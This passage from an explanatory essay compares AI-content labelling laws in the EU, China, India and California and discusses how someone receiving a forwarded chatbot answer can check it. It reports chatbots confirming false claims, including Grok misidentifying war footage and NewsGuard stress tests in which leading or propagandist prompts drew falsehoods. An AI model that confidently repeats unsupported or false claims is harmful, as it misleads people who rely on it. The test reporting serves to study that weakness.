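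Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Under the code, companies' terms of use should also prohibit deliberately removing metadata. But the Act places no duty on a daughter who copies only one sentence, and the guidelines only encourage platforms to preserve the marks.

A law that punished people for quoting a chatbot to their parents would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. Lawmakers have reasonably chosen to regulate companies and leave families alone, which largely explains the gap in protection for recipients.

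### China, India and California

Other major laws differ most in whether they cover plain text at all.

| Law | Does it cover plain text? | Must the mark survive copying or export? | Who is responsible if someone removes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its 2026 code and guidelines | Yes, but the code exempts text under 200 tokens | As far as is technically feasible | The AI company must make marks robust; private users have no duty |
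| China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025 | Yes | Exported files must contain a visible label | Anyone who removes it maliciously |
| India's amended IT rules, in force since February 2026 | No, only audio and visual content | Yes; services must not allow its removal | The online service, which can lose its legal protection |
| California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025 | No, only images, video and audio | The hidden mark must be permanent or very hard to remove, as far as is feasible | The AI company, and businesses that license its system |

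China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* come closest to covering a pasted answer. They require a visible label on AI text, but a chatbot can put it in the text or in the interface around it, and a label in the interface isn't copied with the text. To address this, the measures require a visible label in the file when a service lets users download, copy or export content. This works well for a document, but it is less clear how it applies to a sentence that someone selects and pastes into a chat, since no file is transferred.

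The Chinese measures also require users to declare AI content when they publish it on online platforms. Platforms must check files for hidden labels and tell the public when they find one. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter or hide a label. A daughter who copies only the useful sentence from a chatbot's answer is not obviously acting with malice, so this rule may not apply to her.

India's deepfake rules cover audio, images and video that depict a person or event in a way that people could mistake for the real thing. A service that lets people make such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. It must not let users remove either. A chatbot answer pasted as text is outside these rules. A screenshot of one probably is too, because a picture of text does not depict a person or event.

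California's act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. AI companies with more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. If a business that licenses an AI system removes the system's ability to add hidden marks, the AI company must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. From January 2027, large platforms, including mass messaging services, must not knowingly strip provenance data from content, as far as technically feasible. This could stop messaging apps from discarding the metadata in AI images, but it won't affect text.

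The laws that leave out text may still be sensible, since a label is much more useful on a deepfake than on an answer about medicines. Watermarking short text is also so unreliable that a legal duty to do it might achieve little. None of the four laws requires a mark to show how likely an answer is to be correct.

### Checks that a recipient can make

A recipient who has doubts can ask another chatbot, but its answer may be badly wrong when the news is still breaking. *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, a 2025 AFP report in The Star, describes social media users asking a chatbot to verify claims during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and getting more falsehoods. According to the report, Grok mistook old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan for a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase. Grok also said that a video of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's response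 to Indian strikes.

Those users had done what media literacy courses recommend and looked for a second opinion before believing a video. But Grok answered them even though reliable reports were scarce. DW's *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?* (2025) likewise notes that chatbots do worst with new false stories that are spreading fast, and improve once fact-checkers have published something for them to find.

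DW reports two tests by the ratings company NewsGuard. In the first, researchers put 15 false claims from a pro-Russian network to chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots confirmed the claims in a third of cases and gave the correct facts in fewer than half. In the second test, in January 2025, they confirmed a little over a quarter of false claims across 2,100 responses in seven languages. When prompts from people seeking to spread the claims were excluded, about 16% of answers were wrong. NPR's more recent test suggests that chatbots have become better at resisting propaganda.

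McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told DW that rewording a question hardly helps, and suggested comparing sources, which could include asking several chatbots. How much this helps depends on whether the chatbots make the same mistakes. Suppose the father checks 80 forwarded answers, ten of them wrong, with a second chatbot. It accepts 90% of the true answers and 16% of the false ones, the latter being NewsGuard's figure. About one in 40 of the answers it accepts would be wrong, down from one in eight in the original set. More than half of the answers it rejects would be wrong.

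If the second chatbot instead endorsed half of the false answers, perhaps because both chatbots drew on the same bad web page, about one in 14 of the endorsed answers would be wrong. So agreement between chatbots is mildly reassuring, but there is strong reason to ask someone who knows when they disagree. The second chatbot will also reject some true answers, so the father shouldn't stop taking a tablet because two chatbots disagree about it.

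A second chatbot should handle a question about two common medicines better than one about a war, because reliable information about the medicines has been available for years. The father can also tell it about his kidneys and list all his tablets, which his daughter may not have done. But he would have to use a chatbot himself, and most people over 65 never do.

A button that checks the evidence, like the one in Liao and Sundar's experiment, would help only if it were forwarded with the answer, for example on a share card. Otherwise the father is better off reading the leaflet in the packet or ringing the pharmacist, who may have a record of his prescriptions. For a voting deadline, he could ask the local election office, and in either case he wouldn't need to know whether AI wrote the message.

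He can also ask his daughter, "Where did you get that?" If she says it came from a chatbot, he has learned something a watermark could not have shown him in a four-word message. But people seldom ask, as the recorded British conversations showed.
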